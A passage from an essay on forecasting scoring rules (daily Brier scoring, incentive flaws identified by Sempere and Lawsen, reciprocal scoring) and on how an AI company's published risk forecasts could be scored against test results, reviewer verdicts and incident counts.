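If only the final forecast counts, delaying a revision doesn't affect a forecaster's score. Any small benefit from waiting, such as looking consistent for two more months, is then enough to make her wait. Daily scoring penalizes the delay and also rewards partial revisions. If she moves her forecast halfway to her new estimate on day 20, she avoids three-quarters of the penalty for waiting.

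A bonus for each revision would pay people to react to noise, and the risk of needless revisions is a common objection to rewarding revision at all. The Brier score discourages needless revisions, because a forecaster who moves from a justified 60% to 70% for no reason worsens her expected score by 0.01 for every day she stays there. But it hardly rewards small corrections. Moving from 10% to a justified 12% improves the expected score by only 0.0004 a day, which may not be worth a busy person's time.

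The large geopolitical tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied scored forecasts for each day a question was open, yet many participants still revised too seldom. Daily scoring removes a reason to delay revisions, but it cannot make people log in. The tournament had no comparison group scored only on final forecasts, so its results can't be used to measure how much daily scoring helped.

Details of the rule matter. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, sometimes rewards people for publishing much higher probabilities than they believe. Daily averaging can have this effect when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening on day 10 of a 100-day question and cannot happen later. If it happens, the first ten days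 make up the forecaster's whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only a tenth of it. Her best report for those days is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

even though she believes 10%. The organiser can fix this by always dividing by 100 days and counting the days after the event as perfect scores. Her best report is then 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen also explain why a crowd's forecast can lag behind the evidence. Some scoring systems encourage people to copy the crowd's forecast on many questions, and those who do so rarely revise. If 20 out of 100 forecasters move from 10% to 60% and the rest stay at 10%, the simple average rises only to 20%. Giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, reduces the lag.

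### What to score when the event is a catastrophe

Brier scores cannot do the same for forecasts of catastrophe, because events may never show which estimate was more accurate. Errors among small probabilities also barely affect the score. A forecaster who stays at 0.1% when the evidence justifies 1% understates the risk tenfold, but the expected penalty is 0.000081 a day, about a three-thousandth of the penalty in the example above.

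The long wait also introduces the distortion that Hoga and Lehmann found among forecasters who prefer early credit. They considered four remedies and concluded that the problem is inherently hard to solve. They also describe what Lerch and colleagues called the forecaster's dilemma. People pay most attention to forecasts after a disaster, so someone who always predicts disaster can look more accurate than a skilled forecaster. The period after an incident is therefore a bad time to start deciding which risk assessors deserve credit.

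Assessors could instead predict results that will soon be known, such as the outcome of a test that nobody has run yet. In each risk report, Anthropic could publish the probability that a model will reach 85% on the company's root-cause test before the next report, and revise it as evidence arrives. An outsider could then score the forecast's accuracy for each day. Accurate forecasts would not prove that the company's tests measure danger, and Anthropic could influence the result because it trains the model.

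A company could also publish a forecast of the verdict an outside reviewer will later reach. Suppose it rates a risk "very low" but thinks there is a 70% chance that a reviewer with full access will call it "low" in six months. Publishing the 70% would reveal a revision the company already expects, and scoring the forecast against the verdict would reward the company for disclosing that expectation early. This works only if the reviewer is independent and decides without seeing the forecast. Otherwise the company can improve its score by influencing the reviewer.

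Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a related method, reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. On questions with known answers, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. This is encouraging for questions that nobody can settle in time, but two groups can share a mistake, and the experiment did not test whether a company would publish bad news about its own product. Using reciprocal scoring to pay or grade AI companies' assessors is still only a proposal.

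A third possibility is to score predictions about failures that are common enough to count, such as how many incidents a new search of the company's records will find. When Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July, it could have given the probability that a wider search would find a fourth. By giving a high probability, it would have warned readers that the first account was incomplete. A low one would have hurt its score by September.

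The organiser of such a scheme should choose the questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can keep her average from getting worse by skipping every question where the probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the exact probability. A company free to choose its questions would have the same reason to avoid the borderline thresholds where readers most need its estimate. The organiser should also avoid ranking assessors against one another, because that discourages them from sharing evidence that could help a rival.
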